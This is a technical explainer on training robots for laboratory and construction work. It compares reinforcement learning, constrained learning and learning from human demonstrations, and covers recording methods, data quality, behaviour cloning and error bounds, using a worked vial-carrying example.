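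Laboratories have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Powder clumps, liquid sloshes, and many depth cameras measure glass poorly because light passes through it. Molaei and colleagues note that two widely used simulators, Bullet and MuJoCo, are limited in simulating soft or granular materials.

An error of this kind can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the simulated liquid sloshes too little, so that only one crossing in 100,000 ends in a spill. A crossing is then worth about 16 − 1.6 = 14.4 points, more than the detour's 12. The agent learns to cross, and in the real laboratory it spills once every 1,000 trips. Varying the simulated liquid helps only if the range includes liquids that slosh as much as the real one.

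RL has nevertheless worked on some laboratory jobs. Yuki Kadokawa and colleagues used it to teach a robot to weigh out powder, and Gabriella Pizzuto and colleagues used it to teach one to scrape powder off the inside of a vial. Both teams trained in simulation and then moved the policy to a real arm. Weighing suits RL unusually well because a balance measures how close the robot is to the target weight, and an engineer can turn that number directly into a reward.

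### Learning under a constraint

Constrained RL takes the harm out of the reward. The engineer writes a separate cost, c, for each step and sets a limit, d, on the total:

maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

If the cost c is 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise, then a limit of d = 0.0001 allows an average of one spill in 10,000 trips. The engineer no longer has to work out that a spill should score −160,000, because the algorithm can find the weight itself. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering λ when the average is under.

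However, the method finds the right λ by breaking the limit. Let c be 1 for any trip that uses the walkway and let d be 0, so the rule is never to cross. Suppose the agent already knows that the walkway route scores 16 and the other route scores 12, and that λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 after each crossing. The agent keeps crossing while 16 − λ is more than 12. After 13 crossings, λ is 3.9 and the walkway still scores higher, 12.1 to 12. After 14, λ is 4.2 and the agent changes route. It has broken the rule 14 times, although the engineer wrote the rule down before training began.

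Starting with a large λ would help, but the agent would still have to step on the walkway to learn where it is. A better fix is to give the control software a map and have it block any command that leads onto the walkway. This works because somebody can specify in advance which movements break the rule. Movements that cause spills are hard to specify in advance because they depend on how full the vial is, how thick the liquid is and how sharply the wrist turns.

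Grütter and colleagues used a simpler method, ending an attempt as soon as the agent broke a safety limit. The limits included moving the base faster than 0.1 m/s, moving the bucket faster than 1.2 m/s and dropping the boulder. An agent that broke one could not earn the 20 points for finishing. They also required the bucket to enter the soil at a suitable angle, but switched this rule off for the first stage of training so that the agent could learn lifting first. Relaxing the rule is sensible in a simulator. An agent that has to obey every rule from the start may never get far enough to learn the task.

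Molaei and colleagues suggest constrained methods of this sort for preventing thrown rocks. This looks feasible, since their simulator tracks the rock's position at every step and an engineer could set a limit on its speed outside the bucket. But someone has to think of each constraint first, and an engineer who forgot to put the walkway in the reward would probably have left it out of the constraints too.

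### A comparison on construction tasks

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks*, set out to compare RL with learning from demonstrations on the same job, installing panels. In one simulated workplace, a robot arm picks up a panel from a desk and places it on a stand. In the other, an arm lifts a panel from the ground and fits it into a tilted frame.

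The RL method was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its reward for picking up the panel was only a penalty for distance from the target. Hu and colleagues compared it with three vision-language-action models that were already trained on large collections of images and robot recordings. They trained these models further on demonstrations of the two tasks and tested each one 50 times.

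| Model | Task | Demonstrations | Picked up | Placed | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Pickup only | 100 | 100% | – | – |
| Small network copying actions | Pickup only | 100 | 100% | – | – |
| π₀ | Desk | 100 | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| π₀.₅ | Ground | 200 | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| OpenVLA | Desk and ground | 100 and 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Q-network needed 100 demonstrations to pick up the panel every time, half as many as π₀.₅. Because it also learned from demonstrations, this is not a test of RL against learning from people. A small network that only copied the recorded actions did just as well, but Hu and colleagues preferred the Q-network because the small one overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples better than new ones. The panel was always in the same place for the Q-network but moved slightly between tests of the larger models. The Q-network also received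 forces and joint positions instead of camera images. There are no results for it beyond the pickup, so the comparison leaves out the hard part of the job, where even π₀.₅ failed one time in five.

The figures for human effort are more useful. To give demonstrations for the Q-network, a person moved each of the robot's joints with a slider, and first had to practise until they could keep collision forces low. At about three minutes each, 100 demonstrations take five hours. The larger models learned from demonstrations given through a keyboard interface, which needed no practice. Hu and colleagues also had to add noise while tuning the Q-network to make it robust, which was more work for the engineer.

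They also mention a problem that the success rates do not measure. A policy trained with a reward based only on distance may risk hitting construction materials on its way to the panel. The demonstrators were careful to avoid hard contact, but the reward did not penalize it.

### Agents that work without demonstrations

General-purpose AI models now offer another way to avoid both the 30,000 attempts and the five hours at the sliders. They can write a robot's control program or steer the robot directly, using what they have already learned about objects and tools.

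*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026) reported that an agent designed for software work succeeded in 85–96% of attempts on three simulated benchmarks, though it had the large advantage of being able to read the exact state of the simulation. By November, a similar approach was working on real robots. Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) summarises a test in which an agent with no demonstrations or task-specific training succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across twelve tasks. On a simulated benchmark, it scored 85.6%, against 49.2% for the best vision-language-action model.

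For ordinary handling tasks, then, a robot no longer needs either a reward or a demonstration of the particular job. Whether four failures in 108 would be acceptable with an open vial depends on how many of them were safety violations.

Having an AI model choose a robot's every step can be very slow. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 took about 29 minutes to complete a task with a simulated gift box this way. The researchers therefore had AI models write control programs and used 1,000 successful runs as demonstrations for π₀.₅. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, about the same as Opus, and it finished in two minutes. The programs succeeded 96.7% of the time, but they had access to information that π₀.₅, working from cameras, did not.

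The agents can also build the simulator. The newspaper report *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) describes work at the University of California, Berkeley, on a robot that wipes ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The team gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a simulator. In under an hour, the model built a working simulation that included how the sponge deforms. Agents then wrote a control program, improved it in the simulation and ran it on the real robot, which wiped the rod.

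In one test, though, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. A video of a rod standing still shows little about its weight, whereas a video of a sponge being squeezed shows a good deal about how soft it is. The team gave the video of the failure to the agents, which corrected the simulation and the program. This approach takes far fewer failures than RL, but it still involves learning from an accident, and even one might be unacceptable if the robot were handling a beaker of acid.

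Other results suggest that the same gap between simulation and reality remains. The RAI Institute, which trains policies in simulation and moves them to real robots, says that badly modelled dynamics can lower their success rates. In *KnowDemo* (2026), policies trained only on simulated demonstrations, generated from videos of people, succeeded in 50–70% of real trials at tasks such as closing a microwave door. They failed when something hid the object or the furniture was far from its position in the simulation. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* describes agents that build whole simulated rooms. Each scene can take several hours to build, and the rooms do not yet include deformable objects such as sponges.

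Some developers skip the simulator and let the agents practise on real robots. In *ENPIRE*, a system from Nvidia, coding agents choose, run and revise the training method, and they reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into position, sorting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, learning to push the block took one agent about five hours and eight agents about two. The robots fail repeatedly during those hours, which does almost no harm when the task is pushing a block across a table.

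The tasks matter a great deal here because none of them involves corrosive liquids or a loaded excavator bucket. The cutter is about the most dangerous object used, and the rest are things like cups, fruit, boxes and sponges. The most commercial use is parcel sorting, where 张 reports that the Berkeley method lets each of Ambi Robotics' machines sort over 15,000 more parcels a year.

Delicate contact also still seems difficult. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), the models Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each received five human demonstrations of four tasks and then controlled the robot themselves. Their success rates were low for folding a cloth and closing a lid. In response, the researchers added short human demonstrations of how to correct small errors. Closing a lid is a routine part of handling chemicals, so a laboratory that adopts such an agent may still need a chemist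 to show it how.

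## Collecting the demonstrations

The engineer should choose the recording method before deciding who will demonstrate or how often, because no later stage of training can supply information that the recording left out. For example, a chemist closing a lid feels the thread catch and stops turning when the resistance rises, but a camera doesn't record either sensation.

### Recording methods

The most direct method is hand guiding, also called kinesthetic teaching. Software makes the robot's arm feel almost weightless, and the expert moves it through the task by hand while sensors record its position. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand guiding with a joystick and with hand gestures, and found that hand guiding was generally the easiest and most efficient, especially for precise alignment.

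Hand guiding records where the arm went, but not the commands that would take it there. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recovered the commands by having the robot replay each recorded path and taking the difference between the recorded position and the robot's current one at each moment. This works while the arm moves through air, but not when it has to press on something. Their controller behaved roughly like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one, so it pushed only when the commanded position was beyond where the arm could reach. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, for example, pressing with 10 newtons requires a commanded position 2 cm beyond that point. The recording contains only positions the arm reached, so a robot that follows it barely presses.

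One person demonstrated three tasks by three methods, giving 100 demonstrations for each combination. Hand guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and for turning a glass upside down, but not for pressing the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle. A force sensor does not necessarily help during hand guiding, because it also picks up the teacher's push. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) reports that the force readings from hand guiding were unusable for this reason, and *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) includes a similar warning for factories.

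In remote operation, or teleoperation, the expert moves a joystick, a handheld controller or a second arm, and the robot follows. The system records the actual commands, and the expert can stay away from the acid or the excavator bucket. Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that the recordings match what the robot can physically do. But every hour of recording takes a robot and a person, the controls are clumsy, and operators often can't feel what the robot touches. The 12 students in the user study by Li and colleagues needed less practice with hand guiding than with remote operation and found it more intuitive. Most would still have chosen remote operation for collecting a large set of demonstrations, because pushing an arm around all day is tiring.

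Demonstrators can also work in virtual reality, without a physical robot or controls. In *Learning from demonstrations*, Duan and Zou (2023) used a headset that tracked the demonstrator's bare hand, and a simulated arm with suction cups copied the hand's movements to pick up and install a tile. An agent trained by RL alone never installed the tile. It mostly learned to keep away from it, because it lost points for knocking it down. An agent trained first on 60 demonstrations and then by RL succeeded in 97 of 100 simulated tests. Nobody can get hurt recording demonstrations this way, but the demonstrator can't feel the tile's weight or edges.

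You, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Based Robotic Imitation Learning*, put touch back. Their demonstrator wore a headset and pushed a handle on a real robot arm to fit one simulated pipe inside another. Whenever the simulated pipes collided, the real arm resisted. You and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations with forces and 20 with readings from a simulated distance sensor, then trained a separate agent on each, with RL afterwards. The agents succeeded in the following share of simulated trials:

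| What the agent sensed | RL without a demonstration | One demonstration, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | 40% | 81% |
| Distances to nearby surfaces | 15% | 28% |

Sensing forces helped even without a demonstration, so the gap between 81% and 28% doesn't come from the demonstrations alone. But a demonstration added about 41 percentage points when it included forces and 13 when it didn't. The collision model was simplified, and a real pipe may behave differently.

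Laboratory work often requires operating equipment as well as moving an arm. In *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration*, Sasaki, Komeno and colleagues (2025) had a chemist work with a handheld copy of the robot's gripper in one hand and a small game controller in the other. Cameras tracked the gripper, while the controller operated motorised jigs that pressed a pipette's plunger, clamped a bottle or redirected a flow of liquid. The system recorded the movements and the jig states together. During replay, the robot moved on to the next recorded point only when it was close enough to the current one and the jigs were in the right state. The robot took about 2.8 times as long as the chemist, but the plunger still went down with the pipette in the right place.

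After one demonstration, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts at handling a bottle and all ten at pipetting. It also completed a longer sequence, sampling and diluting coloured water, in all three attempts. It transferred about 0.59 g for a target of 0.600 mL, and 7.6–7.7 g for a target of 8.00 mL. If both liquids had the density of water, these amounts were 2–5% too low, an error that only some analyses would tolerate.

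Video of people working is easy to collect, but it leaves out more information than other kinds of demonstration. It records no forces and no commands that a robot could carry out, so the engineer has to reconstruct the actions afterwards, as *KnowDemo* did in simulation.

### Choosing the experts

An engineer could record one expert, for consistency, or several, for variety. The contractor Sundt Construction has tried several, using excavators fitted with an autonomous system from Bedrock Robotics. The excavators have loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock into trucks. Dan Green, Sundt's senior project manager, told ENR in *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* that very experienced operators teach the system and that "every operator is different". He described the result as the knowledge of several operators consolidated into one, which he called very powerful.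 Sundt is testing the system as Bedrock's partner, so this is a customer's impression rather than a measurement.

Whether combining demonstrations helps depends heavily on how the training program combines them. In *Robot Imitation through Vision, Kinesthetic and Force Features with Online Adaptation* (2018), a person painted a wall four times, deliberately following a different path each time. A standard method blended the four paths into one close to their average, which painted only 43.75% of the wall.

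In the vial example, averaging could be dangerous. Suppose there are two 8-step detours, one around each end of the walkway, and one chemist always turns left while another always turns right. If a left turn is −1 and a right turn is +1, the average is 0, which is straight ahead across the walkway, a route neither chemist ever took. Some methods avoid this by representing both options and picking one, but labeling each recording with its demonstrator's name is still sensible. If the policy does something strange, the engineer can then retrain it on one expert at a time.

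### How many demonstrations, and of what

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measures how success changes with the number of demonstrations. A robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars had to put a green felt ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied. At 17 seconds each, 200 demonstrations take just under an hour, not counting the time spent putting the balls back.

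Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, each set containing the smaller ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π₀.₅ are vision-language-action models that had already trained on recordings from other robots. Cowling scored 1,340 trials on the real arm, with a limit of 30 seconds each. The main comparison gave these success rates, based on 40 trials per figure for the first three rows and 20 to 50 for the others:

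| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π₀.₅ | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The ranking changes between 50 and 100 demonstrations. With 25, π₀.₅ led ACT by 43 points, far too much to be luck. With 100, ACT led by 18 points, which could just about be luck. Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, so with 200 demonstrations π₀.₅ trained on each frame only about twice, while ACT trained on each nearly eight times. Longer training might have raised π₀.₅'s score. The safer conclusion is that earlier training on other robots helps a great deal when demonstrations are scarce, and that on this task the advantage had disappeared by 100 demonstrations.

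An engineer with 25 recordings from a busy chemist should therefore probably start from a pretrained model. If the results are poor, training more of the model's weights may help without new recordings from the chemist. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of the weights in π₀.₅, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. With 17% of the weights trainable and the same demonstrations, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

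The last two rows of the table show a fault in the recordings. In the median demonstration, the operator didn't move for the first 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy, when trained on these recordings, never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the idle start from each recording, this happened in 15 of 150 trials. SmolVLA, which was trained on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200.

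Both policies probably froze partly because they predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. For the first frames of most recordings, the correct prediction was to stay still, and a robot that stays still sees the same picture again and makes the same prediction. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, far enough to include the first movement, and it never froze. Prediction length can't be the whole explanation, because π₀.₅ predicts about as far ahead as SmolVLA and never froze either.

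A frozen arm is harmless, but in 48 of the 1,340 trials the arm hit the basket, the table or the camera. Many of these collisions would have counted as safety violations if the gripper had been holding an open vial.

Small studies can easily mislead an engineer about how many recordings a task needs. Duan and Zou report that their agent installed the tile in 82% of tests after 10 demonstrations, in none after 20 and in 97% after 60. Ten extra demonstrations are unlikely to have done that much harm, and chance in training seems a better explanation. Cowling similarly found that, of two Diffusion Policy models trained on the same 100 demonstrations with only the random settings changed, one succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the other in 0 of 20.

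The variety of demonstrations can matter more than their total number. Cowling cites work by Lin and colleagues in which the number of different environments and objects mattered more than the number of demonstrations in each. For the vial, this means recording trips with different fill levels, liquids of different thickness and a sometimes untidy bench, rather than 50 trips with the same half-full vial.

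One easy way to add variety is to replay a movement while changing the scene. In *CACTI* (2022), an expert guided a robot through each of ten tasks five times. The robot then replayed each recording 20 times while the expert rearranged the other objects, which made 100 recordings per task. Because the replays change the images but not the movement, they can teach a policy to ignore clutter but not to reach for a vial in a new place.

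How varied a robot's demonstrations must be also depends on how far the engineer can keep its surroundings fixed. Sasaki and colleagues' system needs only one demonstration because jigs keep everything in place. If a bottle moves, the robot can't adjust, and any small change to the procedure means demonstrating the whole sequence again. A camera can reduce the need for fixed positions. In *Revolutionizing Clean Energy Labs*, Xu, Gu and Skinner (2024) at Imperial College London had a robot paint cathodes for fuel cells. A depth camera found the cathode, and the robot adapted a painting path learned from people to fit it, with 100% coverage.

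### Recording recoveries

Experts seldom get into trouble, so their recordings give a policy few examples of how to recover after drifting off course. Pomerleau foresaw this problem for the ALVINN van.

Suppose the chemist in the vial example nearly spills on one trip in 200 and recovers each time. The chance that 50 demonstrations include at least one recovery is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Collecting 20 recoveries would take about 4,000 trips. A clumsier demonstrator would provide recoveries sooner, but would also carry the vial badly in many of the demonstrations.

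The engineer can instead ask the chemist to stage errors. The chemist first puts the arm in a bad position, such as with the vial tilted or the gripper off-centre, and then recovers. The recording should start after the mistake, or the policy may learn to make it. Twenty staged recoveries with coloured water might take an afternoon. However, the chemist has to guess which mistakes the robot will make, and robots make some that no chemist would think of.

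Simulated faults suit mistakes too dangerous to stage, such as dropping a full beaker. In *ExT*, an operator taught a simulated excavator to recover from obstacles this way. Pomerleau's shifted camera images took even less work, but they worked because geometry gives the right steering for a van half a metre too far left. No such formula exists for liquid that has started to slosh in a vial, and an agent trained in a simulator that models the liquid badly would learn the wrong recovery.

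The third method is to disturb the demonstration as it happens, for example by nudging the arm or adding small random errors to the operator's commands. The operator corrects by reflex, so the recordings cover positions just off the normal path, where a policy is most likely to drift. The training data should pair each position with the command the operator gave, not the disturbed one the robot carried out. Disturbances have to stay small when the vial holds anything harmful, so this method mostly teaches small corrections. It seems the best default for ordinary drift, with staged or simulated errors used for rarer accidents.

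The comparison by Li and colleagues indirectly supports using imperfect demonstrations. Hand guiding produced more consistent actions, while remote operation took the arm through a wider range of positions, and both properties were associated with better data. Policies trained on a small number of hand-guided demonstrations plus a larger number from a VR controller did 20% better on average than policies trained on either kind alone. Li and colleagues didn't test recovery separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovery.

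Even when the data contain some recoveries, a policy may not learn them reliably. Cowling trained two Diffusion Policy models on the same 100 demonstrations. Both usually missed the ball on the first attempt, but one went on to reach it in 7 of 10 trials and the other in 2 of 20.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

A chemist who stages a near-spill deliberately does the job less well so that the robot learns more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing so can be a mistake in their game, because the person may earn more reward overall by accepting less now to give the robot more information.

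Suppose the laboratory also has a doorway that people hurry through, and the usual 8-step detour never goes near it. A chemist who always takes that detour scores 12 per trip but teaches the robot nothing about the doorway. A 10-step route that approaches the doorway and then bends around it would show the robot how to avoid it, but scores only 10. Five such trips score 10 points less in total than five usual detours. If the usual detour is blocked on one trip in 50, that makes 20 blocked trips in 1,000. If a robot that doesn't know about the doorway loses 30 points each time by carrying the vial through it, the five demonstrations could prevent a loss of 20 × 30 = 600 points.

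The lesson works only if the robot interprets it as a lesson. A program that assumes people work efficiently might infer that the chemist likes long routes, and a policy that copies actions would take the longer route itself. The robot's way of interpreting the person is part of the game's solution, but labeling the recordings that are lessons would be a reasonable substitute in a laboratory.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, objects that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher must also think about how the robot learns. This is a fair objection to asking chemists for perfect lessons, but people may teach anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect demonstrators to depart from expert behaviour to communicate better. It may be simplest to ask for normal work first and record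 a few deliberate lessons separately.

### Signs of bad data

As far as Potter understands, only a fraction of the data from remote operation is useful for training. Some of the faults in this data are visible before training starts.

Conflicting styles are the easiest to measure. For each recorded action a, Li and colleagues find the K recorded moments when the arm was in the most similar position and take the average action there, ā. They then calculate

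variance = average of (a − ā)²

over the whole set. In the vial example, if every chemist turns left at the edge of the walkway, every a is −1 and the variance there is 0. If half turn left and half turn right, ā is 0 and the variance is 1. A high figure is a reason to watch the recordings rather than delete them, because this version compares only arm positions. Two chemists may have acted differently because the vial was in a different place.

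Deciding which pauses to cut takes more judgement. Cowling removed idle time only from the start of each recording, where it had no purpose. Chemists also pause to let a drop fall or a solution settle, and cutting every still frame would teach the robot to skip those waits. If a wait depends on something like a colour change, the robot needs a sensor that detects the change.

Habits that break procedure are harder to spot because the task still succeeds. An experienced chemist may leave a bottle open between two pours, and an experienced operator may swing a bucket over a truck's cab to save a few seconds. A policy trained on these recordings will do the same, more often and without the expert's sense of when it is safe. Someone who knows the written procedure, preferably not the demonstrator, should therefore review the recordings. A program can do part of the review if the equipment's state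 was recorded. In Sasaki and colleagues' system, for instance, it could check that the clamp was holding the bottle whenever the gripper turned the cap.

Some bad demonstrations look fine. Of the 20 force demonstrations that You and colleagues recorded, two produced agents that succeeded only 41% and 39% of the time, hardly better than RL without a demonstration. The cause is unknown. Training a separate agent on each recording identified them, but this would be slow for a large set.

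The last fault is a cue that the expert uses and the robot can't sense, such as the sound of a pump running dry or the feel of a thread catching. In the recordings, the expert seems to act differently in identical situations, which also raises the variance. The engineer can test for this by having the chemist do the task remotely, using only the robot's cameras and sensor readings. If the chemist can't tell when the lid is closed, a policy trained on the same information probably won't be able to either.

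## Copying the expert's actions and correcting the copy

With usable recordings in hand, the engineer can train a policy by behaviour cloning, which treats copying the expert as a prediction problem:

1. Split every recording into pairs, each consisting of an observation o and the action a that the expert took.
2. Set some whole recordings aside for testing.
3. Adjust the policy π until its output matches the expert's action as closely as possible in the remaining pairs.
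4. Check the match on the recordings set aside, then run the policy on the robot.

The test set should contain whole recordings because neighbouring moments of a recording look almost identical. A policy that trained on moments 500 and 502 would get moment 501 right without having learned anything general.

For motor commands, the usual measure of a mismatch is the squared error. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write the objective as

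minimise E‖π(o) − a‖²

where E is the average over the recorded pairs. Some policies give a probability π(a | o) to every possible action instead of outputting a single one. For these, the engineer maximises the average of log π(a | o), which makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Neither formula contains a reward, and the robot doesn't move during training, so training can't spill anything.

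### When the expert has two good options

Training on squared error blends conflicting demonstrations into an average. If the vial recordings contain equal numbers of left turns (−1) and right turns (+1) at the edge of the walkway, a policy that outputs x has an average squared error of

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

The error is 2 for either turn but only 1 for x = 0, so training pushes the policy straight ahead across the walkway.

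A mixture model avoids this by outputting several candidate actions, each with a probability and a spread, from which the robot picks one. Two equally likely candidates at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, make the recorded turns about eight times as probable as the best single bell curve does. However, the engineer has to choose the number of candidates in advance.

Diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies don't need that number. They refine random noise into an action. To train a flow policy, a program mixes the expert's action a with noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps. In theory, starting noise below zero would become a left turn and noise above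 zero a right turn.

In practice, these policies often keep only one of the options. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block into place. The block started half a turn from its target, so pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and the training data balanced the two directions exactly. Each policy still pushed the block mostly in one direction, in 97.6% of attempts on average, and that direction varied between policies.

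An exact formula for the refinement, calculated from the same demonstrations, produced both directions about equally often, so diffusion itself is not at fault. Early in the refinement, a noisy left turn and a noisy right turn look much the same, so the best prediction is close to their average. As the noise clears, the network has to respond sharply to small differences, but the trained networks responded only 5.6% as strongly as the exact formula. Zhang and colleagues improved this by pairing each action in training with similar noise instead of random noise. On three simulated tasks with two options each, the rarer option became 6 to 14.6 times as common.

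Always choosing the same valid option is usually safe. A vial robot that always turns left stays off the walkway and has trouble only when something blocks the left end.

It is also unclear how often averaging does harm. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with squared-error policies that used the same networks on 28 benchmarks. The two did about equally well on most of them, including the T-shaped block, and flow policies were clearly better only on a few tasks that need high precision. Replacing the flow policy's action with the average of 64 possible actions lowered success only from 97% to 95% on the block and from 80% to 76% on hanging up a tool. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies to producing the action in several steps, with noise added during training. A policy with only two steps and no random choice did about as well as the flow policies.

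Benchmarks may contain few situations where the average of two good actions is dangerous. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that a task typically needs several options only at certain decision points. For the vial, the obvious decision point is the edge of the walkway. The engineer can start the policy there many times, with an empty vial and the walkway closed, and check whether it ever goes straight on. An even simpler approach would be to ask every chemist to turn left when demonstrating.

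### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and carry out some or all of it before predicting again. The usual explanation for why this helps is that a chunk commits the robot to one option, so it doesn't start turning left and then switch to another direction.

Predicting actions in chunks can also help a policy copy a pause. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who stops for several steps on reaching a drawer handle. The scene doesn't change during the pause, so a policy that predicts one action at a time can only give some probability to waiting and some to pulling. A policy that predicts several actions together can include the whole wait and the pull that follows in one chunk.

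To find out whether commitment matters, Lazzati and colleagues compared chunks with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. They tested these in simulation:

| Policy | Average of 90 household tasks | Hanging up a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One action, latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action, observation a fixed number of steps old | 94.0% | 51.6% |
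| One action, observation a random number of steps old | 93.6% | 71.8% |

The policies in the last two rows don't commit to a sequence of actions, yet they beat chunks on the 90 tasks, and the random version came close to chunks on the tool. Commitment therefore can't be the main reason chunks work. Lazzati and colleagues argue that people's actions partly depend on what they saw a moment earlier, and that older observations contain less of the robot's accumulated error. Using observations of several ages also helps, much as averaging several forecasts does.

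Chunks make the robot slower to react, though. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 32 lasts 0.64 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover 0.9 metres. A robot that finishes each chunk before checking its sensors again could hit someone who was out of its way when the chunk began. The engineer can have the robot carry out only the first few actions of each chunk, or give a separate controller the power to stop it.

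### How errors compound

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a robot changes what it observes next when it makes a mistake. If the vial drifts a little off the usual path, the policy has to act in a situation that the recordings barely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the 8-step detour takes T = 1,000 motor commands, or 20 seconds at 50 a second, and that the policy has a chance ε of 1 in 10,000 of a wrong command each time. The chance of at least one error on a trip is

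1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The cost of an error depends on whether the robot recovers. If it never does, an error on the first command spoils all 1,000, an error on the second spoils 999, and so on. The expected number of off-course commands is then about

ε(1,000 + 999 + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2 = 50

This slightly overcounts. The exact figure is 48, because a robot that is already off course can't leave it again. If the robot always recovers within five commands, the expected number is at most 5εT = 0.5. The average of 50 is also a little misleading, because about nine trips in ten go perfectly and the tenth is off course for about half its length.

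Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of copying can grow with the square of the task's length. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a trip, π\* is the expert, and each command has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. For the vial, the bound allows 100 extra off-course commands, twice the estimate above. The worst case is when all the errors fall on the first command. An average rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 commands could mean a 10% chance of an error on the first command and none afterwards, and a 10% chance of 1,000 off-course commands gives an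 expected 100.

Under different assumptions, the cost grows only in proportion to the length:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, which behaviour cloning never measures. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within five commands, u = 5 and the extra cost is again 0.5. But the expert can't undo an acid spill, so if every command after a spill counts as a failure, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

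### Revised bounds for continuous actions

The quadratic bound is too pessimistic for some tasks. Let n be the number of recorded trips and |Π| the number of policies training can choose from. The older analysis allows a shortfall proportional to T² log|Π| / n. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reduces this to T log|Π| / n for training that maximises log-probability. The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the same network controls every step.

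The improvement comes from treating each recorded trip as a single test. A candidate policy that makes an error on 9.5% of trips has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) of matching all 100,000 actions in 100 recorded trips, so training would almost certainly reject it.

This argument suits actions chosen from a list, such as left or right, where a prediction can match exactly. Motor commands are continuous, so a policy might output 0.501 when the expert's command was 0.5, and no number of recordings will remove such small differences entirely. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves.

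Their proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same commands, each with its own expert. The recordings aren't enough to tell which machine the policy is controlling, and any smooth policy that imitates well makes one of the two unstable. If each reaction makes a deviation 2% larger, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would in principle grow to about 400 metres over 1,000 commands, whereas it would shrink to almost nothing if each reaction made it 2% smaller.

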